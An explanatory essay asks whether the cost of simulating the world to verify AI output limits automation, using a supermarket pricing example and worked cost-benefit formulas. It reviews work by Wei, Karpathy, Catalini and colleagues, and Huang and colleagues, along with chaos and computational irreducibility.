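# Could the cost of simulating the world limit how many jobs AI automates?

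## The argument and its terms

One argument about the limits of automation starts from the need to check work. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce program code, contracts, designs and business plans at low cost, but the recipient still has to find out whether the work is good. Often its quality becomes clear only after people use it. Finding out beforehand would require simulating part of the world, and the computing for a good enough simulation may cost more than the answer is worth. It may then remain cheaper to have people act in the world and judge what they see, in which case some work stays with people however capable AI becomes.

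### A supermarket changes its prices

Suppose a supermarket chain with 300 shops has an AI system that proposes new prices for 20,000 products. The system produces the list in minutes. Whether the prices are good depends on the shoppers, who may buy more, switch to a cheaper brand or drive to a competitor. The chain has three ways to find out how they will respond before it changes every shelf label.

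A simulation is a computed stand-in for part of the world that predicts what an action would cause. For example, a supermarket could test new prices on artificial shoppers with budgets and habits, and a computer would add up the sales. Analysts can write the shoppers' rules by hand, or they can build a learned simulator by training a neural network to learn the rules from years of till receipts. Either kind is useful only to the extent that it has fidelity for the question at hand, meaning that its predictions match what really happens. A simulation might have high fidelity for next week's milk sales and very little for whether families change supermarkets over a year. If the prices that did best with artificial shoppers do worse with real ones, the drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

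The chain could instead ask a manager with twenty years of pricing experience to spend an afternoon on the list and strike out whatever looks wrong. Or it could try the prices in ten shops for six weeks and compare the takings with those of ten similar shops. Those six weeks are the feedback latency, the time between taking an action and being able to know its result.

The simulation, the manager and the trial are all verifiers. A verifier is anything used to tell a good output from a bad one, and it can be a person, a test, a simulation, a sensor or the outcome itself. The verification cost is everything the chain spends or loses in learning whether one output is good, including the delay and the harm an error does before anyone notices it. For the trial, that means six weeks of delay plus whatever the ten shops lose if the prices are bad. The chain could also print the labels without checking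 the prices. This is unverified deployment, which means using AI output unchecked because checking doesn't seem worth the cost.

The verification share is the fraction of a task's original staff hours that must still go to checking after AI does the rest. If pricing used to take the staff 1,000 hours a month, and 150 of those hours must still go to checking, the verification share is 15%.

### Five premises

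Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI output has value only if someone or something can tell good output from bad.
2. For much work, the test is what happens in the world after people act on the output.
3. Predicting that by simulation takes computing that grows steeply with how much of the world the simulation covers, in how much detail and over how long a time.
4. People can supply the same information for less.
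5. So people keep a role in such work, and automation has a limit.

Premise 1 is too strong as it stands. *The boundary of automation is the boundary of verification*, an online note that defends a closely related argument, concedes that some tasks get automated with poor checks because errors in them do little harm, and gives machine translation of low-stakes text as an example. This leaves a narrower claim, that checks matter where mistakes do serious harm. A bad price list in 300 shops would count as such a mistake, but a bad price on one brand of mustard hardly would.

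Premise 3 is about computing, and the supermarket example shows why the amount needed would grow. Wider scope means adding the competitors, who will change their own prices in response. More detail means replacing an average shopper with two million separate households. More time means following all of them for a year, while each competitor's move changes the chain's next one. How steeply the computing needed grows, and whether a rougher simulation would be enough, are empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between physical systems and markets.

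Some simulations take little time to run. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns an operator's request into candidate strategies and a digital twin, a simulation of one particular real system, tests them. In eight runs, with the researchers as operators, simulating took a little over two minutes on average, both for the strategies the system recommended and for those it rejected because throughput was too low. Nobody measured the human effort, which was probably the larger part of the work, since only three of ten strategy requests went through without help. In one run, the language model misread the request and the simulation spent 129 seconds testing the wrong thing, so fast simulation did not remove the need for someone to check that the system was answering the right question.

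The weak point of premise 4 is the phrase "the same information". A simulation gives a prediction, a manager gives an opinion, and a trial gives an actual outcome. An afternoon of the manager's time may cost far less than simulating two million households in detail, yet the chain may still not know what those households would do. Comparing the costs is fair only if the checks are of similar quality.

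No one appears to have published these five steps as a single argument. The closest thing to a founding statement is *The long pole of runaway AI is an accurate simulation*, a short note from 9 June 2025 in the technologist Alex Komoroske's weekly mailing list, *komoroske-updates*. Komoroske observed that AI improves very fast wherever a computer can simulate the result of its work. For example, a program can render React components, the building blocks of many web pages, and show the model what appears on the screen. Komoroske wrote that simulation was already good enough for protein folding too, but not for complex phenomena with many interactions, where people have an advantage because they can act and watch how "the distributed computer of the real world" responds.

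Komoroske wrote about how fast AI could improve itself. The note does not mention jobs, and it claims that some things are impossible to simulate, not that they are too expensive to simulate. One of its premises is also out of date. Komoroske wrote that language models cannot try an action and see what happens, but an AI agent with access to the chain's systems can change a price on Monday and read the till data on Friday.

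*Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes nearly the same cost comparison. The developer of an AI system has to pay for every simulation used to train it, whereas a working market generates feedback as a by-product of buying and selling. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) provide the link to the wider economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which models human checking as the constraint on growth.

### When checking is easier than producing

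Checking work is often easy, and if it always were, the argument would be weak. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 blog post, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku. A puzzle takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Similarly, a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. In both cases, the checker looks only at the one result that the producer had to search for.

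Checking a solution can take as much work as producing it, or more. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

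Like the diet, the price list is hard to check fully. The manager will spot at once that the chain's own beans now cost more than the famous brand, but a quick look at the list won't reveal a slow loss of regular customers. General statements that "verification is easier than generation" are therefore of little help. Much of the intuition behind them comes from problems in the class computer scientists call NP, which is defined as the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Since these problems are easy to check by definition, they give no reason to expect that price lists will be too.

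People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Both take work to write, but each later check then takes almost no effort. A simulation can be reused in the same way. A chain that spends a large sum on a model of its shoppers can use it on every price list for years, so the manager's afternoon should be compared with the cost per check, including each check's share of the cost of building the model.

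### Training signals and acceptance checks

Wei was mainly interested in training. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, an automatic check scores each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this method as the major new stage of model training in 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025).

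Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that it has five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Pricing does quite well on the last property, since profit is a number. It does badly on speed, because each answer takes six weeks, and the number of shops limits how many trials can run at once. Weather, holidays and competitors add noise to the results.

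Karpathy applied the idea to employment in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argued that in the 1980s the best predictor of which jobs computers would take over was whether someone could specify the task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. The best predictor now, he argued, is whether a computer can verify the result, because a model can then practise the task. Practice requires an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts and rewards them automatically. Real shoppers fail the first condition because the chain cannot return them to their earlier state once they have seen a price.

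The evidence for this is suggestive but somewhat circular. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. But he adds that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few of them for comparison. According to a MarketNews summary of a later interview, Karpathy has added a second factor alongside verifiability, the attention that laboratories give to a task in training. Slow progress on some kind of work could therefore mean only that laboratories have given it little attention.

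These claims differ from the argument about jobs in a more important way. Wei's law concerns the training signal, a check used to teach a model, whereas the supermarket's problem is the acceptance check, which someone makes on finished work before relying on it. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim similarly distinguishes a problem whose own solution can be checked, such as a coding task that comes with tests, from a collection of related problems with known answers. A model can practise on thousands of old competition problems with an answer key, which provide plenty of training signal, and then face a new problem that has no answer key to serve as an acceptance check.

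A test can also be suitable for acceptance but not for training. A six-week trial in ten shops is a good acceptance check for a chain that revises its prices twice a year. It is nearly useless as a training signal, because a model that learned only from such trials would get feedback a few dozen times in a working lifetime.

A limit on training signals need not limit acceptance checks, or the reverse. AI may stay mediocre at pricing if training signals are scarce, unless skill carries over from tasks where practice is cheap (Karpathy allows for this, though with "fingers crossed"). If acceptance checks are scarce, the AI may be superb at pricing and the chain still unable to tell. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost across every user of the model, but somebody has to pay for acceptance checks on each new piece of work. Only the cost of acceptance checks therefore grows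 with the volume of output, and it is the one that could keep large numbers of people employed.

Komoroske's note is about training signals, and so is podcast host Tom Reed's forecast that automated AI research will run short of signal. Both could be right without affecting the pricing department. But one faulty verifier can do damage at both stages. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates simulated office tasks for AI agents, reports that the quality of its verifiers limits both data selection and training. Programmed checks can break on harmless variations, and language models that grade the work can be biased or too lenient. Larger human audits would be needed to find out how often either kind of verifier wrongly accepts or rejects work.

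### The manager, the shoppers and the director

"People" in premise 4 can mean several things. The manager who goes through the price list is a judge, someone who inspects work and decides whether it is good. Most predictions about the future of work are about this role. The economics newsletter Noahpinion predicts that people will spend more of their time over the next few years verifying what AI delivers, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the same shift from producing to evaluating. Judging work involves more than running tests. Keles, a programmer whose writing Wei recommends, points out that a person first has to choose which facts to test, and doubts that two people would choose the same ones for the same system.

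The shoppers are participants, whose behaviour is the outcome. They verify the prices by buying or walking past, and nobody pays them for it. *Grounded Scaling* includes this kind of checking when it lists cleared payments and delivered parcels as sources of truth. Such checking is very hard to replace, because a simulated shopper is only a guess about a real one. But it would create no jobs, even in an economy where AI set every price and relied on customers' reactions to correct it.

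An essay in Scientific American predicts that the last human job will be "human feedback provider", someone who helps AI understand what people want. A person who reports their own wishes is both judging the work and part of the outcome, so this job falls between the two categories. Whether it becomes a paid occupation depends on whether firms can get the same reports free from their customers.

The director who approves the new prices has to explain them to the board if they fail, but may never have inspected the result. Here "verifiable" has another meaning. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* sets out the economists' definition, in which information is verifiable if a contract or a court can rely on it. People can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish that it rained. Similarly, a manager may be quite sure that the new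 prices have annoyed customers and still be unable to prove it in court.

Cheaper simulation would leave the director's role in place, because the demand for a director comes from law and trust. The operators in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* remained responsible for adopting a strategy even though the computer tested one in two minutes. Jobs that survive for this reason are not evidence that computing is too expensive.

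### How strong a limit

The strongest reading of "automation has a limit" is that some human work will never be automated. That would require simulation to stay more expensive than people forever, even as computing keeps getting cheaper, and it would require that no other kind of check could replace simulation. Simulation might stay more expensive if its cost grew steeply with the length of the forecast. If each extra week took ten times as much computing, making computing a thousand times cheaper would let the supermarket forecast only three more weeks for the same money. Whether anything in the real economy behaves like this is an open question.

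A more modest reading is that expensive checking only delays automation until someone builds a better verifier. *The boundary of automation is the boundary of verification* takes this position, because a domain with no reliable check today may have one later. The delay can still matter a great deal to the people living through it, and it could be long where the feedback itself takes years, as with Wei's diet.

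The third reading is that some wages would have a floor: people who check AI output would still earn a decent living even if most other work had gone. Expensive simulation would not be enough to ensure this, because its price only caps what a chain would pay a human checker for the same information. Pay rises towards that cap only if good checkers are hard to find.

People might also keep some work for reasons unrelated to the cost of checking. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind supposes that AI outperforms people at every economically useful task, and concludes that people would still have some work. They would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks because the machines would be more useful elsewhere. In other tasks, customers would prefer a human being or think it wrong to leave a moral judgement to a machine. A pricing manager could still have a job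 in twenty years for any of these reasons.

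## When a human check costs less than a simulation

A firm can calculate whether the price of simulation is keeping its pricing manager employed. A check is worth paying for only if it prevents more loss than it causes, and the firm should choose whichever verifier, the manager or a simulation, leaves it better off. The better choice depends on how good each verifier is, how often the AI is wrong, and what an hour of the manager's time or of computing costs.

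### What one check is worth

Suppose the supermarket chain splits its price list into batches, one for each product category, and decides on each batch separately. The AI gets a batch right with probability p. A right batch earns the chain V, and a wrong one loses it L once the labels are on the shelves. If the chain uses every batch unchecked, it makes on average

pV − (1 − p)L

per batch. Now add a check that costs c. It catches a share d of the wrong batches, but it also wrongly rejects a share f of the right ones. When the check rejects a batch, the chain keeps its old prices, which neither gains nor loses anything. The average becomes

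p(1 − f)V − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the surplus from checking:

(1 − p)dL − pfV − c.

So the check is worth buying when the loss it prevents, (1 − p)dL, exceeds its price plus the value of the good work it discards, c + pfV. If several verifiers pass this test, the best is the one with the largest difference between the two amounts, which may be neither the cheapest nor the most accurate.

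In an invented example, the AI gets 90% of batches right. A good batch earns $500 and a bad one loses $2,000. The manager spends an hour checking each batch, which costs $60, and catches 80% of the bad ones. A detailed simulation of the shoppers costs $400 a batch and catches 95%. Both checks wrongly reject 2% of the good batches.

| Per batch | Manager | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $160 | $190 |
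| Good work thrown away | −$9 | −$9 |
| Cost of the check | −$60 | −$400 |
| Surplus | $91 | −$219 |

Without any check, the chain makes $250 a batch. Having the manager check raises that to $341, while using the simulation cuts it to $31. Higher fidelity wouldn't make the simulation worthwhile, because even a perfect verifier could save only $200 a batch, the average loss from errors.

The manager's advantage depends on skill as much as on price. A manager who caught 40% of the bad batches would add only $11, and one who caught less than about 35% would cost more than the errors prevented. A trial in a few shops that caught 99% of bad batches and wrongly rejected 2% of good ones would beat the manager if it cost less than $98 a batch, including what the chain loses by waiting six weeks.

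### When simulation gets cheaper

The simulation matches the manager's $91 when its price falls to $90, since $190 − $9 − $90 = $91. Going from $400 to $90 takes just over two halvings, so if the price halved every two years, the manager's advantage would last a little over four years.

Even if a simulation cost $90,000 a batch, a thousand times too much to compete with a human check, it would become competitive after about ten halvings in cost, or twenty years at the same pace. A thousandfold gap between the cost of simulating a market and the cost of asking a person would therefore delay automation by about twenty years, and would limit it permanently only if the ratio stayed the same.

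The ratio could stay the same if simulation stopped getting cheaper, if each question needed an ever larger simulation, or if human checking got cheaper along with simulation. In the last case, a manager whose pay halved to $30 an hour would keep the work, because the simulation would have to fall to $60 to compete.

In this example, keeping the manager as a second check after the simulation would lose money, even if the manager worked for free. If the two make unrelated errors, the manager would save about $8 a batch by catching bad prices that the simulation had passed, but lose nearly $9 by rejecting good ones. The manager would be worth keeping only if they were especially good at catching the bad prices that the simulation tends to miss, such as a price increase on baby milk that would anger the public.

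### When the AI gets better

If the AI is right 99% of the time, the manager's check prevents only $16 of loss per batch. It also throws away about $10 of good work and still costs $60, so the chain loses $54 by using it. The simulation at its original price loses $391, so the chain should use neither.

Higher stakes can make the manager's check worth paying for again. The check roughly breaks even if the gain from a right batch and the loss from a wrong one both rise tenfold, to $5,000 and $20,000. If only the loss rises, it has to reach about $8,700. Wrongly rejecting good batches also matters far more when errors are rare. At the original stakes, with an AI that is right 90% of the time, a free check that caught the same share of bad batches as the manager would be worth having unless it rejected more than a third of the good ones. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same check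 would do harm if it rejected more than about 3% of the good batches.

However, improvement in AI doesn't always reduce the demand for checking. It creates work for checkers when the AI goes from poor to middling, and removes that work only when the AI goes from good to excellent. Below 80% accuracy, the chain in this example would lose money by using the AI unchecked, so it would do better to keep its old prices unless a manager checks the AI's work. The manager's hour is worth paying for when the AI is right between roughly 52% and 96% of the time, and it is worth most at 80%, where it adds $252 a batch.

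This is a problem for the argument about jobs, which compares only the cost of people with the cost of simulations. A person can cost less than a simulation in every case and still not be hired, because skipping the check is better than using either. The effect on employment also depends on the number of batches as well as the cost per check, and a chain that can generate prices for almost nothing may want many more of them.

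### The same choice across an economy

Catalini and colleagues apply a similar comparison to all the tasks in an economy. They give each task two costs. The first is

cost to automate = task entropy ÷ (computing power × knowledge).

Entropy here stands for how much someone would have to measure in order to do the task well. It is high for business strategy, where success depends on many subtle things. Knowledge includes both what is public and the private data of firms. More computing or more knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate. The second cost is

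cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ experience.

Latency, the wait until a result is known, ranges from milliseconds for an error in a computer program to years for a venture capital investment. A long wait is expensive even if the expert spends only a few minutes checking, because someone is responsible for the result in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often guess the outcome without waiting for it, but experienced experts also charge more. If pay rises faster than experience shortens the work, hiring a more experienced expert makes the check more expensive.

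Firms automate a task if automation costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a set verification budget. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on which of these conditions they meet.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

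Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone the "verifiable share". It is measured in tasks, whereas the verification share is measured in hours of work. They also define a "measurability gap" as the share of all tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

The gap can understate the risk. If AI can do six of ten tasks cheaply and people can afford to check six, but only three tasks are on both lists, the gap is zero even though three tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the size of that zone drives the danger. They use the gap as a gauge because it converges with the size of the zone once AI can do nearly everything.

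The paper's main result follows from the two formulas. Growth in computing power moves tasks into the top row of the table, and enough growth moves every task there, but it does not change the cost of a human check. The verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to check, so it stops growing while AI's abilities keep improving. It can shrink if experience declines, because every check then costs more.

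In the supermarket example, the verification budget corresponds to the value of the manager's check before subtracting its cost. That value is $151 a batch when the AI is right 90% of the time and about $6 when it is right 99% of the time. In the core model, the budget is the same for all tasks and doesn't fall as AI improves. The model also has no counterpart to d and f, so a check is either affordable or not, regardless of how many errors it misses.

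Catalini and colleagues never compare the cost of simulating the consequences of a piece of work with the cost of having a person judge it, which is a larger omission for the argument about simulation. The closest they come is a formula for the cost of using AI to check AI, which divides a constant by computing power. The constant is the same for every task, so checking a sudoku would cost as much as checking a price list against two million households. The cost also falls towards zero as computing power grows, so on price alone AI would eventually replace human checkers for every task.

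People still have a role in the model because Catalini and colleagues assume that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, so its approval is worth little. This assumption concerns the quality of computed checks, but the argument from simulation depends on their price.

It would be easy to add one. Give each task its own constant, small for a machine part and enormous for a retail market. A task then passes from human to computed checking once computing power exceeds

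constant × experience ÷ (wage × feedback latency).

If the constant is fixed and computing power grows steadily, the limit again ends at some date. For the limit to last, the constant would also have to keep growing.

Part of the human role in the model also follows from how it defines verification. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as an automated test of a program, Catalini and colleagues count the check as execution instead. A shopper simulation that the chain could trust would also count as execution. They even treat any task that a computer can simulate perfectly as one that it can automate, and they expect AI to get much better at simulating the consequences of different actions. Their paper supports the idea that checking is a bottleneck, but it gives little reason to think that the cost of simulation will keep it one.

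### Leaving the check out

Firms can use AI output for tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone even when no one has found an affordable way to check it. In its account of the paper, MIT Sloan gives the example of software, where AI writes more code than people can review line by line and "often, the code ships anyway". MIT Sloan gives no figure for how often this happens.

Deploying an AI without checking its output can be sensible. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the stakes are ordinary, the chain should print its labels and accept an occasional bad batch. But a firm that doesn't bear the whole loss from a mistake may skip a check that is worth making. Suppose a wrong batch still does $2,000 of damage, but the chain bears only $800 of it and suppliers and customers bear the rest. At 90% accuracy, the chain gains from paying for the manager's check only if its own loss is above about $860.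 It will therefore skip the check, even though checking would have left the chain, its suppliers and its customers $91 better off in total.

Catalini and colleagues build this into an extension of their model. Each firm sets a verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against the part of the harm from unchecked work that it has to pay for. The budget rises with the firm's liability and with the number of AI agents it runs. It falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want, which has the same effect as raising p in the supermarket example. If liability is close to zero, firms spend as little on checking as they can.

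The paper's historical cases are less convincing. One is Zillow Offers, which bought homes at prices set with the help of an algorithm and collapsed in 2021 after overpaying as the market shifted. Catalini and colleagues present it as an early example of hidden losses building up while the numbers looked good. But Zillow owned the houses and bore the losses, so it already had a strong reason to check. A firm can also skip a check because it overestimates p, and making it liable for the damage will not correct that.

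### Criticism of the model

The paper drew attention beyond economics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, called it a "fun paper" and summarised it favourably. Farsight, a magazine that interviewed Catalini, wrote that the paper lacked the simplicity its title promised but was remarkably clear about the problem. A blog post, *Theory Slop*, was much harsher. It took its title from a remark by Clark and treated the remark as a verdict, but Clark only asked whether the paper was "theory slop", according to a reader who quotes him in the Import AI comments.

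The post's most serious charge is that the idea contradicts itself. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) is as capable as the paper supposes, it should not need people to check its work. A commenter at Import AI made the same objection, which is only partly right. Catalini and colleagues decline to define AGI, and they see the problem as one of trust. However capable the system is, its user still has to find out whether it did the right thing. The supermarket chain would face this too. An AI that is right nine times in ten has a 12% chance of getting twenty batches right in a row, so twenty good batches are weak evidence that it is right 99% of the time. The chain has reason to keep checking while the AI builds up a record. But some of this demand for human checks is temporary, as the objection shows. The paper also needs a reason why a different AI could not do the checking, and its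 only one is the assumption about shared blind spots.

*Theory Slop* also accuses Catalini and colleagues of borrowing their central mechanism, without credit, from the economist Michael Kremer. In Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of all the steps in making a product are multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the whole. In Catalini and colleagues' equations, by contrast, AI labour counts towards output in proportion to its verifiable share. If that share drops from 50% to 49%, output falls by less than 2%.

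The post would have had a stronger case if it had criticised the mismatch between the paper's equations and its prose. Catalini and colleagues write that checking capacity strictly caps the value of AI's work. Their production equation has no such cap, since output keeps rising with more AI labour as long as some fixed share of it is verifiable. The model limits growth through a separate assumption that unchecked and misaligned work uses up resources in proportion to its volume.

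The paper accounts for professional licensing through its liability term, despite another complaint in the post that it ignores licensing. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on work and can lose their careers if it is bad, so skipping the check would be irrational for them. The paper predicts that firms will keep hiring experts in healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is costly to the firm. The complaint is fair to the introduction, though, which calls unchecked use "privately rational" without adding that this depends on the firm's liability.

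The formalism is also loose in its definition of the verifiable share. Catalini and colleagues define this share over all tasks, but when they calculate the harm from unchecked work, they redefine it as a share of the tasks given to AI. They acknowledge the change but use the same symbol for both definitions. In the example with ten tasks, the first definition gives 30% and the second 50%, so the unchecked share is either 70% or 50%.

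The paper also doesn't estimate any of the quantities in its model. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so at $60 an hour the formula puts the cost of verifying a price change at $60,480 divided by the manager's experience. Experience has no unit. It would have to equal 1,008 for the formula to give $60, the cost of an hour of the manager's time, and the paper gives no way to tell whether twenty years in retail counts as 1,008 or 3. The paper also assumes, without measuring it, that the penalty for letting AI check AI is large. The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but not how much work lies in each zone today or when a task will move from one zone to another.

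### Why small differences cause sudden switches

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study the choice for a single worker. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and accept the result without checking. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. Workers differ in execution efficiency, which reduces the effort of doing the task by hand, and in verification reliability, which lets them catch more errors with the same checking effort.

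In their illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. For a worker with an execution efficiency of 0.8, doing the task by hand takes 1 point of effort. Delegating it unchecked saves that point but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the expected payoff by 1.4 points. This leaves the worker 0.4 points worse off, so delegating makes sense only if checking can recover more than that.

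A worker with a verification reliability of 0.35 can get at most 0.395 from checking, and does everything by hand. A slightly more reliable worker, at 0.36, can get up to 0.416, and so gives every task to the AI and spends about three quarters of the maximum possible effort on checking.

The switch is abrupt because the benefit of delegating is the same for each task. If giving the AI one task leaves the worker slightly better off, so does giving it the next, and the worker has no reason to stop halfway. Checking effort also jumps, because the worker has nothing to check until they delegate.

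The worker's use of AI can leave the employer worse off. At a reliability of 0.36, the worker catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the overall success rate falls from 75% to 74.3%. The worker still gains, because the saved effort outweighs the small drop in success. The employer loses, because it has more to lose from failure and bears only part of the burden of the effort. In this example, the employer gains only when reliability is above about 0.39.

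Better AI can lower the success rate of the work. Suppose a worker has the same efficiency but a reliability of only 0.1, does everything by hand, and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, handing over a task unchecked loses 0.7 points from lower success but saves 1 point of effort. The worker now delegates everything unchecked, and the success rate drops to 70%, even though the worker knows exactly how good the AI is and is acting sensibly.

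Huang and colleagues test how much of this depends on their simplifications. If delegating becomes more burdensome the more a worker delegates, the jump from delegating nothing to delegating everything becomes gradual. With the added burden they assume, the worker in the example would make that change as reliability rose from about 0.35 to 0.45. The move from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual in the basic model, but it can become a jump if starting to check at all takes a lot of effort. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the boundaries less sharp, because the same worker may check some tasks and not others.

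A similar jump would occur in the supermarket if the price of simulation fell from $91 to $89, because every batch like the one in the example would move from the manager to the computer at once. Across a real chain, where the stakes differ from batch to batch, the change would be more gradual. Huang and colleagues don't include simulation as an option, and their checkers never reject good work, which makes checking look somewhat better than it is.

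Huang and colleagues apply their model to real data only once, using 38 cases from a single clinician in a set of diagnostic records. They count a case as a success only if the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. Working with the AI cut the average time per case by about a third. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better working without it. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% of 38 cases is one case. They present this application as an illustration of how to fit the model to data, and it can't show whether workers switch as suddenly as the model implies.

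## What it costs to simulate physical systems

The third premise of the argument is that the computing needed for a simulation grows steeply with how much of the world it covers. Physical systems are the fairest test of this premise, because scientists know most of the relevant equations and can measure how each prediction turned out. The computing needed could grow steeply because a simulation has to divide space very finely, because small errors multiply, because a process takes a great many steps, or because the world is far larger than any computer in it. The effect of each cause is calculated differently, and some of the causes have little to do with the price of computing.

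### Finer grids

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate the wind, temperature and moisture in each box, one time step after another. Halving the length, width and height of each box gives 8 times as many boxes. The time step has to halve as well, because the calculation breaks down if air can cross a box in a single step. This doubles the number of steps, so the model needs 16 times as much computation.

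In general, making the grid k times finer costs k⁴ times as much, but falling prices can offset this. If the price of computing halves every two years, as in the supermarket example, it falls by a factor of 16 every eight years, so the same budget buys twice the detail. Covering a larger area adds less to the cost than making the grid finer. Doubling the area at the same level of detail doubles the cost if each box depends only on its neighbours, and quadruples it if everything in the area can affect everything else.

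Costs like these delay a simulation by years or decades. To delay it by centuries, costs would have to grow much faster, as they can when the system being simulated is chaotic.

### Errors that multiply

In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially. If the error at the start is e₀, then after a time t it is about

e₀ × e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast the system magnifies errors. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate, Δ, which happens after a time

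T = ln(Δ ÷ e₀) ÷ λ.

Suppose a forecast is useful for five days when the starting measurements have an error of Δ/1,000. A ten-day forecast then requires an error of Δ/1,000,000, because doubling the length of the forecast squares the required precision.

A computer can easily carry six digits instead of three, but measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely is hard, and more computing doesn't help with that. The simulation also adds its own errors, which grow in the same way. With a common type of method, the error falls with the square of the box width, so cutting it a thousandfold takes boxes about 32 times narrower and about a million times as much computing. Every further five days of forecast would multiply the computing needed by another million. If the price of computing halves every two years, it would take about forty years to fall that far.

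Chaos is the best case for a lasting limit, but it gives people no advantage over AI. A meteorologist with the same incomplete measurements cannot predict the weather three weeks ahead either. Chaos is a reason to wait for the outcome rather than rely on a prediction, whether a person or a computer makes it.

Chaos also limits prediction less than it seems to. Nobody can forecast the rain on a particular afternoon next year, but an engineer can still work out how much rain a roof must withstand. For shorter periods, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions, and count how many produce rain. A check that needs only the odds can therefore cover a much longer period than one that needs the exact course of events.

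### Processes without shortcuts

An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without following the moon day by day. The physicist Stephen Wolfram claims that many other processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that they have no such shortcut. To find the thousandth step of such a process, you have to work through the 999 before it.

A standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Working out one cell's colour 100 steps ahead requires starting from a square of 201 × 201 cells and making about 1.3 million updates. Working it out 200 steps ahead takes about 10.7 million updates, eight times as many. Some patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so no shortcut can work for every pattern.

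Yet an ordinary computer makes those 10.7 million updates in a fraction of a second. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but not the time or cost of each step. A simulation that has to follow every stage of a bridge's ageing could still cover fifty years in one night. The claim supports the third premise only where a computed step costs more than the real one. That may be the case for the turbulent air around a wing, which can be cheaper to test in a wind tunnel than to simulate.

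Even irreducible systems contain what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, where a simple rule holds. Wolfram suggests in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that concepts may correspond to such pockets. His example of a useful abstraction is "big cats", about which people can make general statements without describing every lion. Engineers rely on these pockets all the time. No computer could follow every molecule in a gas tank, but a short formula gives the pressure on the wall. Whether irreducibility matters for checking a piece of work depends on whether the buyer needs a quantity that follows a simple rule, like the pressure, or details that don't, like the paths of the molecules.

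### A world bigger than its model

In 2024, the AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises their core argument, that the world becomes more complex as more computing becomes available for larger simulators.

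If that is right, each check could need an ever larger simulation, and the price gap between simulations and people could last. But this depends on why the world becomes more complex. The atmosphere doesn't get harder to simulate when chips improve. Road traffic gets somewhat harder to simulate once it includes rival companies' driverless cars, and a market in which every competitor uses AI might get much harder. The hypothesis therefore supports the argument less for physical systems than it might for markets.

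Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world it models would need to model itself in full detail too, and a complete model of the agent would be as big as the agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, make this precise by treating the agent as a program that runs inside a larger computation, like a pattern in the Game of Life. They prove that however large the agent grows, its capacity is limited by the part of that computation it occupies. In the problem they construct, any agent that stops learning achieves less than it could.

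These results rule out a perfect simulation of everything. They apply equally to the supermarket's pricing manager, whose brain is also much smaller than the grocery market, so they cannot show which of two imperfect verifiers costs less.

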